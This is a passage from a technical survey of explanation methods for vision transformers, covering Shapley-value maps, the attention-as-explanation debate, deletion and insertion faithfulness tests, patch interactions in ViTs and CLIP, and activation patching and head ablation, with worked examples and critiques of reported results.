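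Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, took a different approach, called ViT-Shapley, which doesn't read the attention weights at all. It scores a patch by how much the class probability changes when the model can see it. The answer depends on which other patches are visible, so the method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players:

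φ(i) = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S + i) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here n is the number of patches, S runs over all sets of patches that exclude patch i, |S| is the number of patches in S, v(S) is the class probability when only the patches in S are visible, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with |S| patches.

Suppose an image has two patches, A and B. The probability of "dog" is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the probability by 0.4 if B is hidden and by 0.6 if B is visible, so A's value is the average, 0.5. Adding B raises it by 0.2 if A is hidden and by 0.4 if A is visible, so B's value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the total rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

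To hide a patch, Covert and colleagues set its attention scores to a very large negative number before the softmax in every layer. Other tokens then receive no information from it, so the prediction is the same as if the model had received only the visible patches. The method uses attention to remove patches and does not use the size of the attention weights to compute the patches' importance scores.

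The method has two difficulties. First, an ordinary classifier is not trained on images with most of their patches missing, and its predictions become unreliable when many are hidden. Covert and colleagues therefore train a copy of it, the surrogate, on randomly masked images to match the original model's prediction for the full image. Second, 196 patches form about 10⁵⁹ possible sets of patches, and a standard sampling method needed more than 100,000 runs of the model for one image.

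To avoid this cost, they train another vision transformer, the explainer, to output a score for every patch and every class in one pass. Its training needs no exact Shapley values. For randomly chosen sets S, it minimises

(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i))²

where ∅ is the empty set and the sum runs over the patches in S. The scores of the visible patches should thus add up to the rise in probability that they cause together. With suitable odds for choosing the sets, and with all the scores forced to add up to the total rise, the Shapley values give the lowest possible loss. Covert and colleagues also prove that the loss limits the explainer's average error, though the map for a particular image can still be wrong.

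Training ViT-Shapley's explainer took about 19 hours for ten ImageNet classes and 60 hours for a set of bone X-rays, on a machine with two graphics cards. Each new classifier needs a new explainer, and an explainer for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have to output 196,000 scores per image. Su and Luo left ViT-Shapley out of their ImageNet tests because it didn't scale to that many classes.

The scores also describe the surrogate, which can rely on features the original model ignores. Suppose the original recognises dogs only by their ears. When the ears are hidden, the surrogate can still learn to answer "dog" from a visible tail, because the original usually answers "dog" for photos that contain such tails. The tail then gets a positive Shapley value.

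## Do the highlighted patches decide the prediction?

A map gives every patch a score, and people tend to read the brightest patches as the reason for the prediction. It takes an experiment to find out whether the prediction would change without those patches. Researchers first debated this for text models, where attention highlights words instead of patches.

### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and then use a single layer of attention to average the word vectors. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

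Neither held consistently. On a set of movie reviews, attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving out each word. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for its prediction. The alternative weights favoured "was", but the model's output was 0.01 (clearly negative) with either set of weights.

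The correlation is weak partly because the network mixes information between words. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "waste" already contains information about the words around it, so a high weight on that position also covers those words. Similarly, patch tokens in the late layers of a vision transformer contain information from other patches.

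Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce the replacements. Alternatives were also easy to find because a two-class model reduces a review of 179 tokens on average to a single number, and many different weightings give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore see attention as one possible explanation of a prediction.

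They proposed their own tests, including one that trained models with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On two topic-classification tasks, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01, so the learned weights can't explain much there. In detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, they gave a simple network without access to context a fixed set of weights for each text. On the diabetes task, the network scored 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions while attending differently. These alternative weights also did much worse than the BiLSTM's on two of the other three datasets, and equally well on the third. The BiLSTM's weights therefore usually contained more information about which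 words matter, even though the two models made nearly the same predictions.

The dispute continues. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are wrong, and that the effective part of the weights has a causal role in language tasks that depend on context.

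Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute and distinguishes plausible explanations, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. Attention weights are part of the computation, so they show where a head collects its information. But a radiologist who wants to know whether the model would still report a tumour without a certain bright spot needs a faithful map, however plausible the attention looks.

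Kadem and Zheng also describe a test of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). If an explanation is faithful, removing the parts it marks as important should change the result a lot, and removing the parts it marks as unimportant should change it little.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test applies the first of these conditions to a map. The researcher removes all the patches one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. After each removal, she runs the model again and records the probability of the class it originally predicted. She then plots this probability against the share of patches removed. The area under the curve is small if the probability falls early, so a smaller area means a more faithful map.

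The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the patches back, again from the highest score to the lowest. Here a larger area is better. Suppose an image has four patches, and the model gives these probabilities for "dog":

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Lowest score first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |

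Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the first step in the top row adds 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.175 to the area. If both tests hide patches in the same way, removing the three lowest-ranked patches leaves the same image as inserting only the highest-ranked one. The insertion curve is then the second row read backwards, so its area is also 0.675.

The gap between the two areas, here 0.35, combines both tests in one number. It averages zero for random orders, because reversing a random order gives another random order. A single area has no such fixed baseline. A model that starts out 99% sure will tend to have a larger deletion area than one that starts out 60% sure, even if both maps rank the patches equally well, so comparing areas across models requires a random-order baseline for each model.

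### Four methods on one model

Su and Luo ran this comparison on ViT-B/16, setting the 196 patches to zero one by one. They tested BiCAM against attention rollout, the relevance propagation method of Chefer and colleagues, and AGCAM, another method that weights attention by class gradients.

| Method | ImageNet, highest first | ImageNet, lowest first | ImageNet gap | Gap on two-class VOC scenes |
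|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.205 | 0.474 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.174 | 0.514 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BiCAM | 0.165 | 0.548 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Rollout's gap of 0.27 on ImageNet is far above the zero expected from a random order, so its map finds patches that the prediction depends on. When a photo contains two classes, rollout's gap drops to 0.15, while the gaps of the other three methods grow. Rollout's drop is expected from a map that is the same for both classes. Results on two-class photos from COCO were similar, with gaps of 0.18 for rollout and 0.44 for BiCAM.

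The three class-specific methods performed similarly. On ImageNet, AGCAM was slightly better than BiCAM at finding the most important patches, but BiCAM did better overall because it ranked the unimportant patches more accurately.

Su and Luo developed BiCAM and ran the comparison themselves. They chose BiCAM's settings on VOC, where its lead over AGCAM was widest, and report no similar tuning for the other methods. They left out ViT-Shapley because its gap was only 0.294 on ten ImageNet classes, but they don't give the other methods' results on those classes. These concerns could change the order of AGCAM and BiCAM, but class-specific maps beat rollout on photos with several objects by a large enough margin that this result still holds.

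### The fill can decide the result

Removing part of a photo makes it unlike the images the classifier was trained on. If the probability of "dog" falls after a researcher blacks out an ear, the model may have relied on the ear, or the black square itself may have lowered the probability. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and the size of the problem depends on what replaces the removed part.

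Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The model processes each scan slice by slice with a DINOv3 network. They removed patches in 5% steps, in four ways: setting them to an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the darkest value in the scan, or masking them inside the attention computation, as Covert and colleagues did. The table gives deletion areas for a random order and for three of the class-specific methods they tested. Grad-CAM weights the patch vectors of a layer by class gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM apply gradients to attention matrices.

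| Way of removing patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dark value | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.352 |
| Extreme bright value | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.373 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.377 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.412 |

When patches are replaced with the extreme dark value, a random order lowers the model's confidence about as fast as any of the maps, probably because dark patches disturb the model wherever they are. With attention masking, the random order does much worse than the maps, so the test can distinguish a good map from a useless one.

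Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their results support a more modest claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the best two in every row, and they differ by at most 0.010, less than the uncertainty of either figure. The comparison with the random order does change a great deal. The study also covers only one model, with 116 test scans and an accuracy of 57%.

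Attention masking avoids strange pixels, but the model still receives an incomplete image, which is the problem that led Covert and colleagues to train a surrogate.

The fill made a bigger difference in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. Each 64 × 64 image shows the working and faulty chips on a silicon wafer, and the models sort the fault patterns into nine classes. The researchers applied rollout to a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM to Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks. Averaged over three training runs, rollout on ViT-Tiny had a deletion area of 0.211 when removed pixels were set to zero, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the other pairs. The researchers then repeated the test on one run of each model, filling the removed pixels from a blurred copy of the image.

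| Removed pixels become | Rollout on ViT-Tiny | Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM on ResNet18 (with added attention) | Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Blurred | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.559 | 0.681 |

Rollout on ViT-Tiny is clearly the best pair with zeros, but with blur it is third of four and almost tied for last. The researchers defend zeros for this task because the background around the wafer is also zero, so setting a faulty chip to zero removes it. Blurring a compact cluster of faults may leave enough of it for the model to recognise. This is a good argument for wafers, but it doesn't apply to photographs, where a black patch is itself a visible object.

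The same study included RISE, which doesn't use the model's internals. RISE hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and scores each pixel by how confident the model was when that pixel was visible. Its deletion areas on the wafers were between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four models, so even rollout was far from the best possible ranking. But RISE hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the deletion test does, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't use the model's response to zeroed pixels.

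### Covering the object is a different achievement

A model may recognise a boat by the water around it, or a dog by its ears alone. A faithful map would then miss most of the object, though people often judge maps by how well they cover it.

In Su and Luo's results, maps that overlapped the labelled objects better were sometimes less faithful. On ImageNet, rollout's maps overlapped the objects better than those of relevance propagation (0.36 against 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match), but its faithfulness gap was smaller. In BiCAM, softening the attention more strongly than in the final version raised the gap on VOC from 0.46 to 0.49 but lowered the overlap from 0.37 to 0.21.

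The wafer study found a similar split on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with every defect outlined. Rollout on ViT-Tiny overlapped the defects best (0.244) but had the worst deletion area of the four pairs (0.770). The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps overlapped the defects only about half as well (0.133) but had a lower deletion area (0.413). The comparison is limited because the models differ, each was trained once, and the task is to tell defective products from good ones. Such a model may classify a blacked-out photo as defective, which would keep the probability high whatever the order of removal. RISE's high deletion areas on the same photos, from 0.656 to 0.938, would fit that explanation.

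If maps don't match the object, one can train the model until they do. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, did this with object outlines. They call the result better "attention", but they work with Grad-CAM maps, not attention weights. During training, they add a penalty proportional to

β − α

where α is the map's average value inside the outline and β its average value outside. A map with 0.2 inside and 0.3 outside adds 0.1 to the penalty, and one with 0.7 inside and 0.1 outside subtracts 0.6. They trained six architectures this way on breast ultrasound images, pets and flowers.

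For ViT-B/16, the maps' overlap with the outlines rose from 4.2% to 44.0% on ultrasound images, from 7.9% to 79.9% on pets and from 5.6% to 80.8% on flowers. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 82.3% on ultrasound images and from 88.6% to 93.8% on flowers, but fell from 86.6% to 84.0% on pets.

Faithfulness improved much less. Pooled over all architectures and datasets, the deletion area was 13.6% smaller than with ordinary training and the insertion area 6.4% larger. Hundal and colleagues emphasise larger improvements, 39% and 35.3%, but these are relative to models whose maps they had trained to match regions picked out by CLIP. If the CAMAL models did about equally well in both comparisons, the CLIP-guided models had deletion areas about 40% larger than ordinary ones, and much of the emphasised gain would come from a poor baseline.

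The pooled figures also don't show how much the ViT gained, and they compare different models, which may differ in confidence. Still, the modest improvement suggests that the trained models rely somewhat more on the object, though training a map to fill the object's whole outline may make it less informative about which part mattered. Hundal and colleagues in a sense accept this, since they think a reliable model should use the entire object.

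### What each kind of map is good for

**Raw attention** accurately shows where a head took its information from, but it is only a rough guide to how important each patch is. In the breast MRI study, the last layer's attention had a deletion area of 0.407 with attention masking, compared with 0.512 for a random order. On the wafers, the class token's last-layer attention in ViT-Tiny scored 0.367, against about 0.48 for a random order. A bright patch in an attention map is therefore worth testing, but it is weak evidence on its own.

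Rollout sometimes ranks patches better because it follows information through all the layers. It lowered the area from 0.367 to 0.211 on the wafers but made no real difference on the MRI scans (0.413 against 0.407). It can help find the patches that matter in an image with a single subject, but it is much less useful for a photo with several.

Class-specific maps are the right choice for explaining why the model gave a particular label, and Poolpol and colleagues tested how much of their advantage comes from class information. They averaged each method's maps over all three diagnoses, using absolute gradients, so the result no longer depended on the class. The deletion area of Gradient Attention Rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as raw attention. Grad-CAM's rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than raw attention.

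A method that works well on one model may not work well on another. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on the MRI scans, but on ViT-Tiny in the wafer study its deletion area was 0.492, no better than a random order. Anyone who relies on such a map should run the deletion test on their own model, compare the result with a random order, and try more than one way of removing patches.

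## Can two patches matter only together?

A map gives each patch one number. Suppose a model can't recognise a dog from its ear alone or its snout alone, but is confident when it sees both. One number per patch can't record this, because the effect belongs to the pair. To measure it, researchers hide the patches separately and together and compare four outputs:

I = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

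Here v is a model output, such as a class probability, when only the named patches are visible. If each patch adds the same amount whether or not the other is visible, I is 0.

Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.1 with neither patch, 0.3 with only the ear, 0.3 with only the snout and 0.9 with both. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The ear adds 0.2 without the snout and 0.6 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4, and the snout's is the same. The interaction and the Shapley values happen to be equal here, but in the table the Shapley values stay at 0.4 while the interaction changes.

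| Neither patch | Either patch alone | Both patches | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

A map of Shapley values would look the same in all four cases. When the interaction is 0.8, the patches matter only together. When it is −0.6, either patch alone is nearly enough, so hiding just one lowers the probability by only 0.1.

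### Complementary and redundant patches

A positive interaction usually means that two patches complement each other, and a negative one that they repeat the same evidence. In *SVARM-IQ*, Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) divided a photo of two Labradors, which a vision transformer had classified correctly, into 16 blocks. Every block had a positive score of its own. Blocks showing an eye interacted positively with blocks showing a mouth but negatively with each other, since a second eye adds little to the evidence from the first.

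This reading assumes that both patches raise the score. If two patches of a cat each lower the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3 on their own, and together lower it to 0.1, the interaction is 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.4, which is positive although the patches are redundant. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) found the same effect in a language model that rates reviews, where several negative adjectives describing one noun interacted positively. The sign of an interaction should therefore be interpreted together with the effect of each patch alone.

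The measured interaction also depends on the choice of output. If two patches each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and together raise it to 0.988, they look redundant on the probability scale, with an interaction of −0.31. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), each patch adds 2.2 and both together add 4.4, so the interaction is 0. Probabilities can't exceed 1, which makes strong evidence look redundant. Kolpaczki and colleagues used probabilities, while other studies use log-odds, so the two sets of values aren't directly comparable.

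### The other patches change the answer

A photo has many more than two patches, and the interaction depends on which of the others are visible. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities:

I(i,j) = (1/(n−1)) Σ_S [v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)] / C(n−2, |S|)

The notation is the same as for the Shapley value, except that S now runs over all sets of the other n − 2 patches. The sets of each size together get the same total weight.

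Suppose the example also has a tail, and that with the tail visible the probability is 0.4 without the ear and snout, 0.8 with either and 0.95 with both. The interaction is now 0.95 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.25. The index averages this with the earlier interaction of 0.4, when the tail was hidden, and gives 0.075. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that the ear and snout act almost independently, though they complement each other when the tail is hidden and are redundant when it is visible.

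To avoid this, some researchers report the interaction separately for each number of other visible parts, called the order of the interaction. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, did so for two vision transformers and two convolutional networks on 50 ImageNet images, using pairs of pixels instead of patches. In Swin-T, pairs with nothing else visible tended to interact positively in images the model classified correctly and negatively in images it got wrong. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, showed no clear difference. The Swin-T result is hard to interpret because an image with only two visible pixels is unlike anything the model saw in training.

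*Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) measured interactions between patches in ViT-S. In a model trained from random weights, interactions were strongest when fewer than 5% of the patches were visible, or about ten of 196. After pretraining on filling in masked patches, they were strongest when between 5% and 50% were visible. The paper concludes that masked training teaches a model to combine a moderate number of patches. That may be right, but the pretrained model was also trained on incomplete images, so it may simply behave more normally when the measurement hides half the photo.

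### How to estimate 19,110 interactions

A grid of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and computing the exact index requires the model's output for all 2¹⁹⁶ sets of patches. Interactions can also involve three or more patches. For three, the formula has eight terms with alternating signs, and there are 1,235,780 triples. Methods for real images therefore sample the sets, group the patches or replace the index with something that takes less computation.

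Kolpaczki and colleagues do the first two. Their estimator, SVARM-IQ, runs the model on a random set of visible patches and uses the result for every pair at once, since any set contains both patches of a pair, only the first, only the second, or neither. For each pair, it keeps a separate running average for each combination of case and number of other visible patches. It then combines the averages using the signs in the formula. An older method, permutation sampling, adds patches in a random order and can update the index only for pairs that are next to each other in that order.

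They checked the estimates on a vision transformer with 144 patches, which they grouped into 9 or 16 blocks. With 16 blocks there are 65,536 possible sets of blocks, few enough to run the model on all of them and compute exact values. In one photo, estimates from 5,000 runs looked almost identical to the exact values, while those from permutation sampling were visibly off.

This is good evidence for 120 pairs of large blocks. But each block is 96 pixels wide in a 384-pixel image, so an ear and a snout may fall in the same block, and their interaction is then included in that block's single score. The error guarantee also assumes a preliminary run for every combination of pair, case and number of visible patches that the method doesn't cover exactly. With 196 patches, that would take nearly 15 million runs. The method works without these runs, but then the guarantee doesn't apply.

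Another way to measure interactions uses gradients. *Explaining Explanations* introduced Integrated Hessians, which fades the input in from an empty baseline and adds up the second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs. This derivative measures how much the effect of one input changes as the other grows. The values for all pairs, including each input paired with itself, add up to the change in output, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. The method detects combinations such as "painfully funny", where "painfully" sounds negative by itself but interacts positively with "funny".

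Finding a small set of patches that is enough for the model to recognise the object takes less compute. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) starts with the patch that gives the highest class probability alone, then keeps adding whichever patch raises the probability most when combined with those already chosen. Each added patch therefore has the highest sum of its own effect and its interaction with the chosen set, so a patch that repeats existing evidence ranks low. For an image of 196 patches, the search needs at most 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 model runs.

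On images that a small model, ViT-T, classified correctly when complete, 4% of the patches (about eight) were enough for 90% accuracy:

| Method that chose the 4% | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Search with interactions | 90 |
| Highest Shapley values | 25 |
| Attention rollout | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 |

Part of this lead comes from the test's design, because the search maximises the model's confidence on a mostly hidden image and the test uses the same kind of image. A test on handwritten digits isolates the role of interactions better. Each image had four digits, and the label was the sum of the distinct digits, so a repeated digit added nothing. When two or three digits were visible, the search did better than a version that ignored interactions.

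The search also selected different patches depending on whether it looked for a sufficient set or a necessary one. In a photo of a duck, the few patches that were enough for a correct classification included some of the sea. When the search looked for the fewest patches whose removal breaks the prediction, it picked only patches on the duck.

### Pairs of words and patches in CLIP

Much of the recent work concerns CLIP and related models, which output the similarity between an image and a text. Scoring each patch and word separately explains such a comparison poorly. For example, a map may highlight a dog, a ball and the words "dog" and "ball" without showing which patches go with which word.

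Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, treat image patches and text tokens as players in one game. For CLIP with a ViT-B/16 and 30 text tokens, that makes 25,425 pairs, of which 19,110 join two patches, 5,880 a patch and a word, and 435 two words. Their method, FIxLIP, approximates the similarity for a set M of visible tokens as

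v(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ e(i) + Σ e(i,j)

where the sums run over the tokens and pairs in M. It hides tokens at random, keeping each with probability p, and chooses the numbers e that fit the resulting similarities best. A p of 0.7 gives more weight to nearly complete inputs, which are closer to what the model saw in training. In the two-patch example, the fit is exact, with e₀ = 0.1, 0.2 for each patch and 0.4 for the pair. To get a single score for the ear, the method adds p times the interaction, which gives 0.4 for p = 0.5 and 0.48 for p = 0.7.

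CLIP processes image and text separately, so sampling a thousand masked images and a thousand masked texts takes 2,000 encoder runs but gives a million similarities, one for each image-text pair. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million similarities per explanation. For models with many tokens, they fit only some of the pairs, such as those among the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores.

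The explanations were tested by giving the model an image made of four ImageNet photos and a text naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of total interaction strength that has the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative elsewhere. A random explanation scores 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single scores) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
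| Shapley values (single scores) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (word–patch pairs) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 (single scores and pairs) | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods with only single scores could not succeed with four objects, so their low values show little beyond the need for pairs in this task. XCLIP, introduced in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024), did better than FIxLIP with two or more objects, but FIxLIP did better on insertion and deletion curves for 1,000 image-text pairs. Baniecki and colleagues think XCLIP ranks tokens poorly on those curves because it leaves out single effects and pairs within the image or within the text. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from pairs of patches. FIxLIP also became less faithful as the number of tokens grew.

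Some pairs show an odd reason for a match. In one photo, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar".

XCLIP's method can't be applied to two patches of the same image. It splits the second derivative into one factor for the image encoder and one for the text encoder, which works only because the two encoders never exchange information. Within one image, attention mixes the patches, so the derivative doesn't split this way. The method can compare patches of two different images, as can the one in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021).

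### Do interacting patches attend to each other?

No published study appears to have compared output interactions with attention weights for the same pairs of image patches. The nearest work, *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021), considers two kinds of pair scores for models that answer questions about text. One measures how much the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects. The other goes beyond raw attention weights by estimating how much each attention link contributes to the answer.

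*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) combines attention and Shapley values differently, by defining the value of a set of tokens from the attention among them. If that value is the sum of the attention weights, the interaction between two tokens equals the attention they give each other by construction, so it would not measure any effect on the class score.

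We should expect attention between patches to differ from their interaction, because two patches can interact through the class token without attending to each other. Suppose the class token receives a signal of 1 from the ear patch and 1 from the snout patch, and a neuron in the next MLP outputs the amount by which the total signal exceeds 1.5, or 0 if it doesn't. The neuron outputs 0 for either patch alone and 0.5 for both together.

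Two patches can also interact through a third. If the ear and snout tokens both pass information to a cheek token in layer 3, the MLP there can combine it, and the class token can collect the result in layer 9. The attention weights between ear and snout could be close to zero in every layer, and the last-layer map would highlight the cheek. For this reason, *SAP-ViT* (2026), a classifier that predicts from the last layer's patch vectors, maps its evidence back to the input patches.

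Interactions can arise even after the last layer. Averaging the patch tokens and applying a linear classifier adds no interactions to the class score, because each token contributes to it separately. Converting the scores into probabilities can create interactions, as in the log-odds example. CLIP's normalization can too, because it divides the image vector by its length, which depends on every patch.

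Conversely, a patch may attend strongly to an attention sink without interacting with it, because the sink's value vector can be close to zero. Any comparison of attention with interaction would have to reduce the weights of 144 heads to something comparable with one signed number per class. It should also control for the distance between patches, since neighbouring patches may score high on both measures for unrelated reasons.

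*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) blocks attention between patches to test how models combine evidence across an image. It uses pairs of images made of the same parts in different arrangements, so a model has to combine the parts to tell the objects apart. In DINOv2-B/14, blocking attention between patches up to two steps apart lowered the score little, while attention beyond that range was both necessary and sufficient for the score. A ViT-B/16 with a lower score depended less on distant patches. Because the experiment blocks all pairs at a given distance together, it shows over what range patches must exchange information, but not which particular pairs must interact.

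## Which heads and connections does a prediction need?

To find out which parts of a trained model a prediction depends on, researchers replace the output of one attention head or MLP at a time, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and measure how the class score changes. This is more targeted than blocking attention between all patches at a given distance, which affects every head at once.

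### Swapping one output between two images

Suppose a ViT-B/16 gives a photo of a zebra a "zebra" score of 12. A researcher uses an image-editing model to replace the animal with plausible grass, and the score drops to 2. She wants to know which components of the ViT account for the 10-point drop.

To use activation patching, she picks one head in layer 8, runs the model on the edited photo and stores the head's output for all 197 tokens. Then she runs the model on the original photo, but replaces that head's output with the stored one. All later layers work from the altered vectors. If the score drops from 12 to 9, the head's response to the zebra contributed 3 points.

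She can also run the edited photo and insert the head's output from the original. The score might then rise only from 2 to 2.5. Both results can be right, because in the first swap the other heads still respond to the zebra, and later layers may combine their signals with this head's. In the second swap, this head's signal is the only one from the original photo. Heads that work together in this way are complementary, but heads, like patches, can also be redundant. If two heads carry the same signal, removing either one barely changes the score, and inserting either one restores most of it.

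Ablation is the simpler form of the test and needs no second image. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros or with its average over many images, and the two can give very different results. If one entry of the output is 5.2 for the zebra and 5.0 for the average photo, replacing it with the average removes 0.2, whereas replacing it with zero also removes the constant 5.0 that later layers depend on, as happened with the register neurons of OpenCLIP.

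The edited photo also introduces a bias, because it still shows the savanna. A head that responds to dry grass gives nearly the same output in both runs, so the swap changes little and the head looks unimportant, even if the model relies on it. The same head could look essential if the replacement were a plain grey image. Any result of this kind therefore depends on the replacement.

### Patching one patch at a time

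Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) apply the same swap to patches in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*. They start from a blank white image and, for each patch of the photo, insert the vectors that the photo produced at that patch and its eight neighbours, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way up. The class token then attends to these nine tokens and to the blank ones, and the resulting class score is the patch's score. Each patch has its own class token, so all the scores can be computed in one additional run.

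CAAP is designed to avoid two problems with hiding pixels. Deleting a patch may barely change the prediction if other patches contain the same evidence, and a single patch inserted into a blank image can't exchange information with the rest of the object. CAAP instead inserts vectors computed after this exchange.

The table gives the difference between the insertion and deletion areas, in points out of 100, on a sample of ImageNet images. The best other method was either ViT-CX, which masks patch vectors, or Libra IxG+, which multiplies activations by corrected gradients.

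| Model | CAAP | Best other method | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | −11.6 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 4.8 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 10.9 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | −5.5 |

Insertion starts from a blurred photo, while deletion fills in a constant value, so a random order would not necessarily score zero. The comparison between methods is still fair, and CAAP does clearly better than the others on three of the four models. Black, white, noise and average-colour blanks gave similar faithfulness, but none of them contains a scene, so they don't test what happens when the replacement keeps the background.

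CAAP's scores reflect the vector at a position more than the pixels there. The method did best when the inserted vectors came from layers up to the middle of the model, where patches of one object attend to each other most. It did worse when it inserted a single token instead of nine. By that depth, a background token may hold information about the object. Large DINOv2 models store information about the whole image in high-norm background patches, which could be why CAAP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in only 41% of images for DINOv2-L, against 73% to 83% for the other three models. Izadi and colleagues also note that the method measures each patch's effect separately and does not fully model interactions between patches.

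### Removing heads

In CLIP models, removing a head sometimes improves the result. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated the 144 heads in a ViT-B image encoder one at a time and found that removing one could raise average image retrieval recall by up to 1.2%.

The gains grew when the study removed all such heads together. Choosing the best of 144 results favors those that scored well by chance, so such gains need checking on fresh data. A better retrieval score also doesn't show what the removed heads were doing. *CIGMA*, a method for scoring the importance of heads, is motivated by a similar concern that pruning for accuracy doesn't show whether the model bases its predictions on the object or the background.

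Waterbirds is a set of images made to answer that question. It shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A model that relies on the background does badly on the unusual combinations, so researchers report the accuracy for the worst of the four groups. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, tested OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 on these images without any retraining:

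| Heads removed | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 76.6 |
| Random heads (five trials) | 49.9 ± 2.5 | 76.2 ± 1.3 |
| "Interfering" heads | 60.1 | 83.3 |

Removing random heads as a control added about three points. The gain from removing the interfering heads was about four standard deviations above the random result, so these heads do contribute to the errors. But at 60.1% accuracy, the model still gets two in five images in the worst group wrong, so much of the problem has other causes.

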